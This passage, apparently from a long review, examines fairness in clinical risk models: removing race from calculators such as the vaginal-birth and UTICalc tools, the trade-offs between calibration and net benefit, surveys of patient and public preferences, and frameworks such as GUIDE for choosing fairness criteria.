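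The developers removed race and ethnicity in 2021. According to *Race-Neutral Risk Calculator Still Disadvantages Black Patients*, a student conference abstract, they replaced them with chronic hypertension. If hypertension is more common among Black women, some of the gap in scores will remain as an indirect effect. The new calculator was about as accurate overall as the old one, but Coots and colleagues point out that its developers did not report accuracy for each racial group.

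*Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) found no significant change in US rates of attempted or successful vaginal birth after the revision, either overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. The rate ratios were between 0.99 and 1.04. Success rates among women who attempted a vaginal birth still differed between groups, at 77.2% for White, 75.0% for Hispanic, 71.0% for Asian and 67.0% for Black women.

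One possible reason is that the calculator had less influence than its critics feared. The Digital Medicine Society reports that New York hospitals that set out to replace it found that their staff rarely used it. Race still often influenced how staff counselled patients, so removing it from a formula does not remove it from a doctor's judgement. The UCSF researchers also found that the calculator's estimate made no difference to many patients who wanted a vaginal birth.

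### Cancer recurrence with and without race

Developers made other changes to the kidney and birth calculators when they removed race, so before-and-after studies cannot isolate the effect of removing it. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) instead built models with and without race from the same data. They used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer. Within three years, the cancer had returned in 13.8% of Black, 13.0% of Hispanic, 12.5% of Asian or Pacific Islander and 9.5% of White patients.

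Including race improved calibration among Black patients. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly. Without race, the slope for Black patients was 1.51 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.93), so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. With race, it was 1.09 (0.76 to 1.45). The overall AUROC was 0.75 in both models. The largest gap in AUROC between groups fell from 0.073 to 0.047, but only because the AUROC for Black patients, which had been the highest, fell from 0.79 to 0.76.

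The next table shows errors at a 5% threshold for closer monitoring. Net benefit is expressed as a percentage of a perfect model's net benefit.

| Group | Cases missed, without race | Cases missed, with race | False positive rate, without race | False positive rate, with race | Net benefit, without race | Net benefit, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% | 62.7 | 60.4 |
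| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% | 72.5 | 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 65.2 | 66.2 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% | 65.7 | 67.5 |

Including race mostly moved errors from one group to another. Given the recurrence rates, the model with race would have missed about ten fewer cases among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients combined, and about ten more among White patients, than the model without race. Including race narrowed the largest gap between groups in the share of cases missed only from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, and widened the largest gap in false positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 points.

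Khor and colleagues conclude that omitting race may worsen predictions for minority patients and lead to inappropriate care. Their calibration results support the claim about predictions, but their net benefit results give mixed evidence on inappropriate care. Including race increased net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients and decreased it for White and Black patients. Monitoring all Hispanic patients would have had a net benefit of 67.5, higher than using the model with race or the one without it.

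The way a developer includes race also matters. Khor and colleagues tried fitting a separate model for each group, and also tried a single model in which race could change the effect of every other variable. Both approaches had lower AUROCs than the simpler models, especially in the minority groups, probably because those groups had too few patients to support so many estimates.

### How many decisions change

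Better calibration helps a patient only if it changes a decision. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, measured this for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They started with recommended risk models that use race. To predict risk without race, they calculated a person's risk as a member of each racial group and averaged these risks, weighting each group by its share of people with the same other risk factors.

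The averaged predictions were badly calibrated. They underestimated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black people and overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people. But few recommendations changed:

| Disease | Decision | Threshold | Same advice from both models | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 | Gain from adding race, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
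| Breast cancer | Preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | CT scan | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The gains are small partly because doctors set the threshold at the risk where the expected value of treatment is zero, so people near it gain or lose little either way. Coots and colleagues count the benefit of treating a person with the disease as 1 and subtract c for the downsides of treatment for everyone treated. For a person with risk r, the expected value of treatment is r × (1 − c) + (1 − r) × (−c) = r − c. This is zero at the threshold t, so c = t and the value is r − t. With a 7.5% threshold for statins, someone with an 8.5% risk of heart disease who doesn't get them loses only 0.01 units. If 2% of people get different advice and each gains 0.01 units on average, the total gain is 2 units per 10,000 people, which matches the result for heart disease.

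This reasoning fails when treatment is scarce. If only people with a heart disease risk above 12% could get statins, a person with a 13% risk who missed out would lose 13 − 7.5 = 5.5 points instead of 1. Using race here raised net benefit among Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from a baseline of 533. The case for including race is therefore much stronger for a model used to ration care than for one used to help a patient and doctor decide together.

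Population averages can also hide larger effects in small groups. In the UK diabetes study by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, a model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian participants, who were 2.1% of the sample. Its net benefit in this group was 32 per 10,000 lower than that of a model that included ethnicity.

Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race were accurate, which guarantees that removing race looks harmful. They also did not retrain the race-free models with new predictors, which a developer would normally do. The American Heart Association took that approach with PREVENT, a newer set of heart risk equations that omit race and can use a measure of local deprivation. Its developers report good calibration for Black patients. However, in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), models without race remained miscalibrated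 even after the researchers added family history and other factors.

### The UTICalc comparison

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fairer predictions lead to fairer results for patients. It used UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. Children this young cannot give a urine sample on request, so a doctor has to insert a catheter, which is uncomfortable. UTICalc recommends a catheter when the risk is 2% or more. A second model then uses the urine results and recommends antibiotics when the risk is 5% or more.

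The first version, from 2018, used age, sex and circumcision, race, the height of the fever and whether the fever had another likely source. The third version, from 2022, dropped race and added the duration of the fever and any history of urinary infection. Anderson and colleagues compared the two on a test set of children:

| Measure | With race (2018) | Without race (2022) | p-value of the change |
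|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rate between Black and other children | 0.438 | 0.141 | below 0.0001 |
| Share of children advised to have a catheter | 58.6% | 56.2% | 0.649 |
| Expected utility | 0.9504 | 0.9499 | 0.536 |
| Gap in expected utility | −0.0151 | −0.0068 | 0.437 |

Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers drew a tree of the decisions (catheter or not, antibiotics or not) and their possible outcomes, such as an antibiotic-resistant infection, and gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The new version came much closer to equal opportunity, but expected utility hardly changed.

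The advice for individual children changed considerably:

| | Catheter newly advised | Catheter no longer advised | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 27 | 7 | 78 |
| Other children | 8 | 35 | 137 |

About 30% of Black children and 24% of the others received different advice. The overall catheterisation rate would have barely changed, but on balance 20 more Black children and 27 fewer other children would have had the procedure.

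Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairness in predictions and fairness in outcomes can diverge. The point is sound, but their test is weak evidence for it. They based the utilities on costs, such as $900 for a simple emergency visit and $1,300 for one with a catheter, and adjusted the scale so that a 2% risk was the point of indifference. They did not ask families how they would weigh a painful procedure against a missed infection. They counted a missed infection as the cost of one more visit and a course of antibiotics, and added nothing for the child's suffering or lasting harm.

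Another problem is that the researchers calculated expected utility from each version's own predicted risks rather than the children's actual outcomes. A version that underestimates the risk for Black children would make their prospects look too good. By the paper's formula, the negative gap means Black children had the higher expected utility under the first version, even though it recommended fewer catheters for them. Recalibrating the predictions barely changed overall expected utility, which is somewhat reassuring.

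The p-values are also hard to reconcile with the reported standard deviations. The change in the true positive gap is two standard deviations from zero and the change in the utility gap is three, so the change in the utility gap should have the smaller p-value. Both results are based on few infections. If 7% of the 292 children in the comparison had an infection, as is typical in emergency departments, there were about 20 infections, including about eight among Black children.

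The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing race, because the new version also had two new predictors. However, an earlier analysis of UTICalc found that removing race narrowed the gap in true positive rates, with little effect on the total number of infections diagnosed.

UTICalc and the cancer models also show that equal opportunity can favor either keeping or removing race. Race lowered the predicted risk for Black children in UTICalc, so removing it helped the model detect more of their infections. In the cancer data, minority patients had higher risks, and removing race made the model miss more of their recurrences.

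### Arguments for keeping race and for removing it

The best argument for keeping race is that patients are entitled to the most accurate estimate available, whatever the cause of their risk. A Black patient whose high risk of heart disease comes from years of disadvantage still needs a statin. Including race can also correct for poor records. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research on family history, which doctors record less reliably for some groups. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups have a family history of a disease, which raises their risk of it from 5% to 15%. If the records capture every case of family history in one group but only a third in the other, people with no recorded history have a risk of 5% in the first group and 7.2% in the second, a difference that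 a model without race cannot detect.

The best argument for removing race is that it is a crude substitute for the things that affect health. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* summarises the view of Darshali Vyas and colleagues that algorithms using race treat social categories as biological, when race stands in for the effects of racism. Removing race gives developers a reason to look for those causes, or for better measurements such as cystatin C. Racial categories are also hard to apply. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes having to ask patients their race, or guess it, to complete a heart risk calculation that offered only "Black, White, or other". Khor and colleagues excluded multiracial patients because there were too few, so their models with race offer those patients no prediction.

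Label bias strengthens the case for removing race. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group, a model that includes race will predict low risk for that group, and may appear well calibrated against the faulty records. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply in such cases. Their finding that including race changes few decisions also supports removing it, since a small clinical gain may not justify the risk of stigma or of encouraging doctors to see race as biological. Nobody has measured those harms on the same scale as the benefits.

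Neither keeping nor removing race addresses inequalities that arise after the prediction. Black women in the US develop breast cancer less often than White women, but their death rate from it is 40% higher. A model that predicts who will develop the disease could be perfectly calibrated, with or without race, and still not reduce the difference in death rates.

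## What patients, clinicians and the public say they want

Whether to use race in a model, and how much accuracy to give up for more equal results, are partly questions of values. Researchers have begun to ask the people affected by these choices for their views.

### Race as an input

In *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,750 US adults online in September 2024. They recruited extra Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents and weighted the answers to represent the country. Given two options, 79.8% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20.1% wanted the doctor to leave race out. The share who wanted race left out was 30.4% among Hispanic respondents, 28.8% among Black respondents, 17.2% among Asian respondents and 17.1% among White respondents.

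The level of opposition depended heavily on the question:

| Question | Opposed to using race |
|---|---|
| Should your doctor use all information, including race, or exclude race? | 20.1% |
| Is it true that a doctor should never use your race in your care? | 22.0% |
| Are you comfortable with race in an algorithm that predicts cancer risk? | 8.8% |
| Are you comfortable if the doctor discusses how and why they use race? | 8.3% |
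| Are you comfortable if the doctor uses race without asking? | 31.3% |

The first question probably overstates support, because it presents race as part of "all available information" and few people want a doctor to ignore information. On the second, only 49.7% disagreed with the statement that doctors should never use their race, and more than a quarter of respondents took neither side. The last two answers suggest that many people object less to doctors using race than to doctors doing so without telling them. Yet only 8.6% recalled anyone telling them that their race had influenced a medical decision.

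More respondents were uncomfortable with an algorithm that used their income (39.3%) or zip code (22.3%) than with one that used race. So developers who replace race with a measure of deprivation, as the American Heart Association did in PREVENT, can't assume patients will trust the new model more.

Interviews give a very different impression. For *Patients' Perspectives on Race and the Use of Race-Based Algorithms* (2023), Schmidt, Shohet and colleagues interviewed 23 adult patients, 15 of them Black, at a Boston safety-net hospital, which treats people whether or not they can pay. Most of the 23 did not know that doctors had used race in equations such as those for kidney and lung function, and most rejected the practice. Patients also described racist encounters with healthcare staff and deep mistrust of the health system.

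The racial mix of the sample explains only part of the contrast. If the 15 Black patients had answered as Black respondents did in the national survey, only about four would have wanted race left out. The subject of the conversation probably mattered too, because an equation that gives a different result for Black patients is easier to object to than a doctor who considers everything. We can learn why people object from 23 patients at one hospital, but we can't estimate how many people do.

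In *Patient-Led Approaches to a Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery Calculator*, Nicholas Rubashkin and colleagues followed 31 people who had had a caesarean, through 64 interviews and 14 recorded prenatal visits. The original calculator, which lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic women, put the participants' chances of a vaginal birth at 12% to 95%. Black and Hispanic participants challenged the implication that their bodies were less capable of giving birth. Marta, a Hispanic woman with a score of 25%, asked "why would my race change what my body does", according to the UCSF Bixby Center.

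*Automating Racism*, which draws on the same 31 patients, describes a woman with a Hispanic mother and a White father. Her score was 40% if her doctor entered her as Hispanic and 56% if entered as White. The doctor suggested White. The clinic used a cut-off to decide who could attempt a vaginal birth, so the choice of category could have determined whether she was allowed to try. She was furious at how arbitrary this was.

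### Accuracy against equal impact

People who accept race as an input may still want a model to make errors equally often in every group. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, asked 1,975 US adults to choose between two algorithms. The "equal treatment algorithm" leaves out attributes such as race and sex. This approach, called unawareness, equalises only the rules that apply to each person. The "equal impact algorithm" reduces the difference in errors between groups but is less accurate. The researchers saw equal opportunity as the typical form of equal impact.

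Each respondent made 12 choices, four each about lending, insurance and health care, for a total of 23,700. Respondents picked the EIA in 53.5% of all choices and in 51.9% of those about health care.

These near-even splits are weak evidence of what the public wants, because they depend on the numbers in the scenarios. The researchers set the loss of accuracy at 5, 10 or 20 percentage points. If they had used only 5, about 65% of choices would have gone to the EIA. Support for the EIA also rose with the size of the disadvantage, from 47% when the equal treatment algorithm was 5% more likely to misclassify members of one group to 61% when it was 20% more likely. Scarcity made no difference to support, although it greatly affects the case for priority in the screening and statin examples described earlier.

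Choices varied as much between participants as between scenarios. The estimated chance of choosing the EIA was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. It was 66% for Black and 54% for White participants, and 62% for women and 49% for men.

Mourali and colleagues doubted that participants had understood the trade-off, and their doubt is reasonable because the wording was ambiguous. If an algorithm misclassifies 10% of men and is "20% more likely" to misclassify women, a reader could take the figure for women to be 12% or 30%. It is also unclear which kind of error is meant.

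They therefore ran a second experiment with 594 people who had passed a comprehension test. It covered only bank loans and gave numbers of applicants instead of percentages. In one version, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the EIA wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in each group. The table shows the estimated share of people who chose the EIA in both experiments.

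| Accuracy lost with the EIA | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | not tested | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | not tested | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | excluded because of a misprint |

With clearer information, support fell much faster as accuracy declined. Better understanding may explain this, but the second group was also younger, considered only loans, and had read that accuracy raises a bank's profits.

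The result is hard to apply to medicine. The EIA wrongly refused 15 of every 100 qualified applicants at every level of accuracy, so the extra errors at lower accuracy must have been loans to people who would not repay, which cost the bank money. The nearest medical equivalent is a model that misses disease equally often in each group but raises more false alarms, which burden patients.

Both experiments also tied accuracy to leaving out race and sex. In medicine, including race can instead improve a model, as Khor and colleagues found for calibration among Black patients with colorectal cancer. Participants who wanted the most accurate model, even if it used race, had no way to say so. The responses Diao and colleagues received suggest that many people hold roughly that view.

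Respondents in another large experiment cared much less about equal error rates. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked about 9,000 US respondents to choose between pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, who ruled on bail or loans. Each profile gave the rate of crime or default and the false positive rates for White and minority people. A false positive was someone wrongly jailed or refused a loan. The gap between the two false positive rates influenced choices least. In the bail scenario, respondents valued closing a 20-point gap about as much as cutting both rates by 3 points.

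The two teams may disagree because they presented the disparity to respondents differently. Mourali and colleagues stated it outright and labelled one option as the algorithm for equal impact. Bansak and Paulson explained why unequal rates raise concerns about discrimination, but left respondents to calculate the gap between the rates themselves, and some who care about such a gap may not have done so.

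The bail results also suggest that people would not support levelling down, which here would mean wrongly jailing more White defendants to match the minority rate. Each extra percentage point of White defendants wrongly jailed lowered a decision-maker's chance of selection by 0.6 points, while each point by which the gap between groups narrowed raised it by only 0.2. Each extra point of minority defendants wrongly jailed lowered it by 0.8. This pattern is closer to the view of Mittelstadt and colleagues, who would improve results for the worst-served group, than to a demand for equal rates. Whether people would weigh missed diagnoses the same way is unknown.

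### Whether people understand the criteria

Two teams directly asked people to choose among fairness criteria. Kecki and Said (2024), in *Understanding Fairness in Recommender Systems*, collected 131 answers through social media, mostly from people in Sweden. Respondents chose a criterion for comparing high-income and low-income patients in two situations. In the first, an algorithm warned a hospital about patients who might need intensive care. In the second, it suggested blood tests for vitamin deficiency.

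For intensive care, the most popular choice was equalised odds, at 34%. But this option was described only as giving a transfer to the same share of patients who needed one in each group, so respondents were in effect choosing equal opportunity. For vitamin tests, 35% chose equal accuracy. No criterion came near a majority in either case.

The answers do not support Kecki and Said's conclusion that people put accuracy before equality when health is at stake. Equal accuracy requires only that a model be right equally often in both groups, so a model that was wrong half the time in both would meet that standard. Kecki and Said also report that a notable number of respondents chose "I do not understand the options". Others may have guessed, since the descriptions put a definition, a warning and terms such as "true negatives" into one sentence.

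The second experiment, reported in *Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026), tested whether guidance helps. The participants were 109 science and engineering students in Zurich, who judged how an employment agency had used predictions to divide job coaching between Black and White job seekers. About half chose among four criteria without help. The rest said which outcomes benefit a job seeker and whether the comparison should cover everyone or only those who would find a job after coaching, and these answers determined their criterion.

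| Criterion | Without guidance (54 people) | With guidance (55 people) | Expected from random answers to the two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Demographic parity | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 | 27 or 28 |
| Equal share who receive coaching and find a job | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Kandul and colleagues argue that the guidance helped people make better-informed decisions, but the last column suggests that the shift may have come from how the questions were structured. The two questions allowed six combinations of answers, and three of them led to equal opportunity. Students who answered at random would have produced almost the same shift, and the researchers' test found no significant difference from random answers. The experiment does show that a questionnaire's design can change which criterion appears popular.

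The students then calculated the gap between the groups under their chosen criterion and rated the fairness of the agency's decisions. They gave lower ratings when the gap was larger, and Kandul and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap mattered more than the choice of criterion. But each criterion had its own fixed gap, from 5 percentage points for accuracy to 23 for the share who received coaching and found a job, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gap's size from the effect of the criterion.

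Earlier results are equally mixed. According to Kandul and colleagues, Megha Srivastava and colleagues found that people's choices about both crime and cancer predictions mostly fitted demographic parity. Kecki and Said report that the same research found a shift towards accuracy when the stakes were high. These results are too mixed to establish a stable public preference for any statistical criterion. Interviews and surveys cited by Kandul and colleagues also found that people who build models are often overwhelmed by the number of metrics and lack guidance on choosing one.

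### What makes patients trust a model

Patients may decide whether to accept care that involves a model, though most will never choose a fairness criterion. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic where AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. Each participant compared six pairs of visits. The table shows how much each feature of a visit changed the chance that someone would choose it, averaged over the other features.

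| Feature | Compared with | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information on data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the US drug and device regulator | No approval | +11.1 |
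| Data disproportionately White, male and wealthy | No information on data | No significant change |

Respondents favoured models trained on representative data but did not penalise those trained on skewed data. They may assume that data are skewed unless told otherwise, or they may not connect skewed data with wrong diagnoses. If the second explanation is right, telling patients what data a model was trained on won't protect those for whom it works poorly. Bracic and colleagues also described performance with a single rating, so respondents could not say how they would judge a model that beats specialists on average but does poorly on dark skin.

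*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) reports similar priorities among 340 US patients who compared labels for a smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. High performance, regulatory approval, oversight by a clinician and evidence of added value over usual care each raised the likelihood of trust by 14 to 19%. Details about data privacy mattered less.

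A clinician's oversight may give false comfort, though its appeal is understandable. In the case that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could overrule the cost-based score but did little to correct its bias.

Three Danish patients with type 2 diabetes, who helped Chakradeo and colleagues prepare their paper on fairness, wanted to understand their risk of future illness and what they could do about it. Chakradeo and colleagues add that some patients value detailed figures, while others may find them confusing or frightening. They recommend telling patients openly whether a healthcare process works less well for people like them. Time is an obstacle. The three clinicians who took part said colleagues often have only 10 to 20 minutes per patient, including paperwork.

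### Clinicians and other users

Clinicians disagree about race as much as patients do, and some know little about how their tools use it. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* reports a 2022 survey of obstetric staff at eight New York hospital sites. Of 356 people invited, 125 replied. Of those, 23% did not know that the birth calculator no longer used race, and 10% believed that race or ethnicity contributes to a successful vaginal birth. Staff who did not use a calculator ranked 11 factors they might consider when advising patients, and 83% put race last. The survey may understate how often race influences advice, because most of those invited did not reply and saying that race matters little is plainly the more respectable answer.

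The 17 clinicians interviewed for *Automating Racism* described what they did with the original calculator. One practice offered a vaginal birth only to patients who scored above 63%. Elsewhere, some clinicians supported low-scoring patients who wanted to try, and one Black patient with a score of 12% had a vaginal birth. Others entered every patient as White or stopped using the tool. Some told patients their conclusion without mentioning the calculator, so the patients had to find out for themselves that race had lowered their score.

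The Danish clinicians raised problems that neither family of criteria would detect. A children's specialist said that the score for inflammatory bowel disease leaves out fatigue, which is a clear priority for patients, including many with mild disease according to the score. A model could predict that score equally well in every group and still not reflect patients' priorities.

A specialist in fetal medicine wanted more attention paid to ethnicity and thought that treating all mothers equally can be counterproductive. Danish growth charts use Scandinavian data, so they can wrongly flag the naturally smaller babies of some Southeast Asian women as too small. The mothers then face extra scans and worry.

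*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports concerns from organisations that use or study algorithms. An insurer says that algorithms influence almost every part of its business, from frontline care to marketing. An academic organisation objects that a score for organ failure mispredicts deaths among Black and White patients in a way that would divert resources from Black patients, which is a complaint about calibration within groups. These organisations chose to respond, so their statements show which arguments are being made but not how common each view is.

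### Judging causal pathways

None of these researchers asked patients whether a particular causal pathway is fair. The experiments on error rates concern statistical criteria. The questions about using race as an input concern causal criteria, but only the direct effect of race. A patient who wants race left out of a model has not said whether the model should take into account an illness that discrimination helped cause.

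The answers about income and zip code come closest to showing whether people consider particular causal pathways unfair. Either can be a mediator between race and disease, and more people were uncomfortable with their use than with the use of race itself. But this discomfort doesn't show that people consider those pathways unfair. They may think of income as private, see no connection with cancer, or fear that doctors would offer less to poorer patients.

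Rubashkin and colleagues asked patients why they thought the birth calculator included race. Patients could answer with a causal explanation without saying whether it would justify a lower score. Suppose Hispanic women had fewer successful vaginal births partly because more of them had high blood pressure, and partly because doctors gave up on their labours sooner. Marta might accept a score that reflected the first cause but not one that reflected the second. Path-specific fairness can keep the first effect and remove the second, whereas counterfactual fairness would remove both. Asking Marta only about the use of race would not show which she preferred.

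Chakradeo and colleagues urge clinicians to ask "what if" questions, such as whether a prediction would change if the patient's sensitive attribute were different and all else stayed the same. This question is sensible, but it tests only the attribute's direct effect on the prediction.

### Whose preferences count

A national average is a poor guide to what the patients affected by a model want. White respondents outnumber every other group, so the overall figure of 20.1% who wanted race left out is much closer to the White figure than to the Black or Hispanic one. Most people in a general survey will also never need a kidney transplant or have to decide how to give birth after a caesarean, so they can favour a rule without being harmed by it.

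Members of a minority group also disagree with each other. About seven in ten Black respondents to the national survey did not choose to exclude race, and roughly a third of Black participants' choices in the first experiment by Mourali and colleagues went to the equal treatment algorithm. A hospital that asked two or three Black patients what Black patients think could easily hear an opinion that most of them don't share.

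Affected patients also have competing interests. When US transplant programmes credited Black candidates with extra waiting time, other candidates may have waited longer as a result. Neither group is a neutral judge, and a vote would not settle the dispute because the larger group could outvote the one that the old equation had delayed.

The surveys probably miss some of the people with the most at stake. Diao and colleagues surveyed only adults who use the internet, read English well and belong to a survey panel. People with poor access to care may also be harder to recruit, and the model studied by Zink and colleagues missed diabetes more often in this group. Interviews at a safety-net hospital reach some of these people, but only those who come to the hospital.

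Many stated preferences also depend on factual beliefs. People who want doctors to use race may assume that it makes a large difference to their care, but Coots and colleagues found that it changes few recommendations. People who oppose using race may believe that outcomes are the same across groups, but they differ, often for social reasons. Diao and colleagues did not give respondents estimates of how much using race changes care or how much outcomes differ, so we cannot tell from their survey how many people would have changed their minds. They caution that preferences alone cannot justify including or excluding race, and that accuracy, equity and health outcomes should also count.

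## Choosing an approach for a given model

A hospital cannot choose a fairness criterion from patients' preferences alone, because the right criterion also depends on what the model is for and how good its data are. Five questions, taken in this order, narrow the choice:

1. Does the model ration something scarce, or inform a decision that a patient and doctor make together?
2. Does the label record what the decision depends on, equally well in every group?
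3. Does anyone know what causes the gap between groups?
4. Are the data good enough to compare the groups, and to trace causes?
5. Which errors and causal pathways do the affected people find unacceptable?

The label comes early because a bad one can make every later check misleading. People's views come last because people need to know the options before they can judge them.

### Rationing or a shared decision

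*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) contains 31 statements about using race in clinical prediction models. Much of the guidance depends on whether the model's use is "non-polar" or "polar". In a non-polar use, the model informs a shared decision, such as whether to have a prostate biopsy. An estimate that is too high can harm the patient as much as one that is too low, so the patient mainly wants accuracy. In a polar use, the model helps ration something, such as donor kidneys, and each patient gains from whatever prediction moves them up the list.

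When a model supports shared decisions between patients and doctors, calibration within groups is the better criterion, with net benefit as a check on whether better calibration makes a practical difference. For these decisions, GUIDE accepts race as a predictor only if its effect is statistically robust, independent of other information doctors can obtain, and large enough to change some patients' decisions. When a model is used to ration a resource, GUIDE also asks developers to report how the model would distribute the resource across groups, and says the decision to include race should depend mainly on whether including it reduces disparities.

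The rule for rationing is open to challenge because it would keep race in a model where race raises a disadvantaged group's priority and drop it where race lowers that priority, even if race improved accuracy equally in both cases. But GUIDE also treats prediction as only one input to a rationing decision. This suggests a more transparent solution, predicting need as accurately as possible and stating any extra priority separately.

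GUIDE's main example uses data on more than a million Americans with prediabetes, among whom Black patients were about 35% more likely than White patients to develop diabetes. Suppose a lifestyle programme has room for the quarter of patients at highest risk. According to Ladin and colleagues, Black patients would make up 31% of that quarter if the model left out race and 51% if it included race. The second figure is hard to believe, because Black patients in the top quarter would then be 13% of the whole sample, which is about the entire Black share of the US population. The percentages are more likely the shares of Black patients who would qualify. Either way, leaving out race would give places to some lower-risk White patients ahead of higher-risk Black patients.

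### Can the label be trusted?

A label is doubtful if it records what the health system did, such as billing, testing or admitting a patient, when the decision the model supports depends on how ill the patient is. A developer can check the label as Obermeyer and colleagues did, by taking patients with equal scores and comparing the groups on a more direct measure of illness, such as laboratory results.

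The likely direction of error in the recorded diagnoses also matters. Ladin and colleagues point out that doctors often miss disease in disadvantaged groups, yet records show more diabetes and more of some cancers in minority groups than among White patients. Missed diagnoses would shrink such a gap, so they cannot explain it. If the records showed less disease in the group that doctors underdiagnose, the gap could be an artefact of missed diagnoses, and a model that included race would reproduce it.

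A developer who finds label bias should fix the label before trying anything else. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of circulatory failure up to 12 hours ahead in intensive care patients in Bern. The records did not show who had circulatory failure, so the label combined high blood lactate with blood pressure below a fixed limit. This worked badly for neurological patients, whose doctors use drugs to keep their blood pressure high. The model caught only 48% of these patients' episodes, but 63% after the researchers raised their pressure limit by 10 units. Neither recalibrating the scores for each group nor training separate models helped. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, because a new label also changes which episodes count.

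If no better label exists, the developer can use a criterion that does not depend on the label, such as conditional statistical parity among patients with the same test results.

### Does anyone know the cause?

A known cause usually suggests a remedy, and the remedy is often something other than a fairness constraint.

| Cause of the gap | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The disease is more common in one group | Keep the difference and check calibration in each group |
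| The training data include few people from one group | Collect more data, and report the uncertainty until then |
| Poor access to care leaves illness out of the records | Ask patients about their conditions, or find a better label |
| An instrument misreads one group | Correct the reading, which may require group membership |
| Clinicians treat similar patients differently | Avoid using their decisions as labels, and address the behaviour itself |
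| Unknown | Compare errors across groups, set a minimum for each, and investigate |

Ladin and colleagues set causal fairness criteria aside, arguing that researchers can rarely identify causal effects from ordinary health records without strong, unverifiable assumptions, and that a complex model can reconstruct race from other variables. The problems with causal estimates described earlier support their caution. But most of the responses in the table require some causal knowledge. So does GUIDE's own advice on label bias, since a developer has to know why doctors miss disease in one group. Developers can often explain how the data arose even when they cannot divide a gap into direct and indirect effects.

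### Are the data good enough?

Comparing errors across groups requires a sound label, recorded group membership and enough people with the outcome in each group. The Bern data did not include ethnicity, so Hoche and colleagues could not check for gaps between ethnic groups. They therefore recommend monitoring patients' outcomes once the model is in use.

The developer also has to decide which groups to compare. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviews 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% defined groups by demographic variables such as sex or race, and none looked at disability or limited English proficiency.

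Mahamadou and colleagues also describe ethical reviews of three predictive tools at Stanford Health Care. They interviewed 20 patients, clinicians and developers and held two focus groups of four patients each. One of their questions was whether any patients were more likely than others to be harmed. The answers identified 11 groups at risk:

- For a tool that discourages unnecessary blood tests, clinicians worried about patients on dialysis, whose results fluctuate, and patients restarting blood thinners after a bleed.
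- For a tool that looks for a rare heart disease in electrical recordings of the heart, a developer mentioned young Black athletes, whose healthy recordings can look abnormal.
- For a tool that predicts readmission, patients mentioned people who cannot read discharge instructions in English.

Mahamadou and colleagues did not test whether the tools actually worked less well for these groups, and all three reviews took place at one institution. But the interviews are cheap, and they produce a list of groups on which to test a model. They can also reveal causes. For example, if people return to hospital because they misread their instructions, they need a translation rather than a change to the model.

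Dividing a gap into causal effects is much harder than comparing errors, and few hospitals can meet the conditions described earlier. Testing for a direct effect of recorded race is much easier. A developer with good data should use both approaches, comparing errors to find out who is worse off and tracing causes to find out what to change.

### Correct, restrict or withhold

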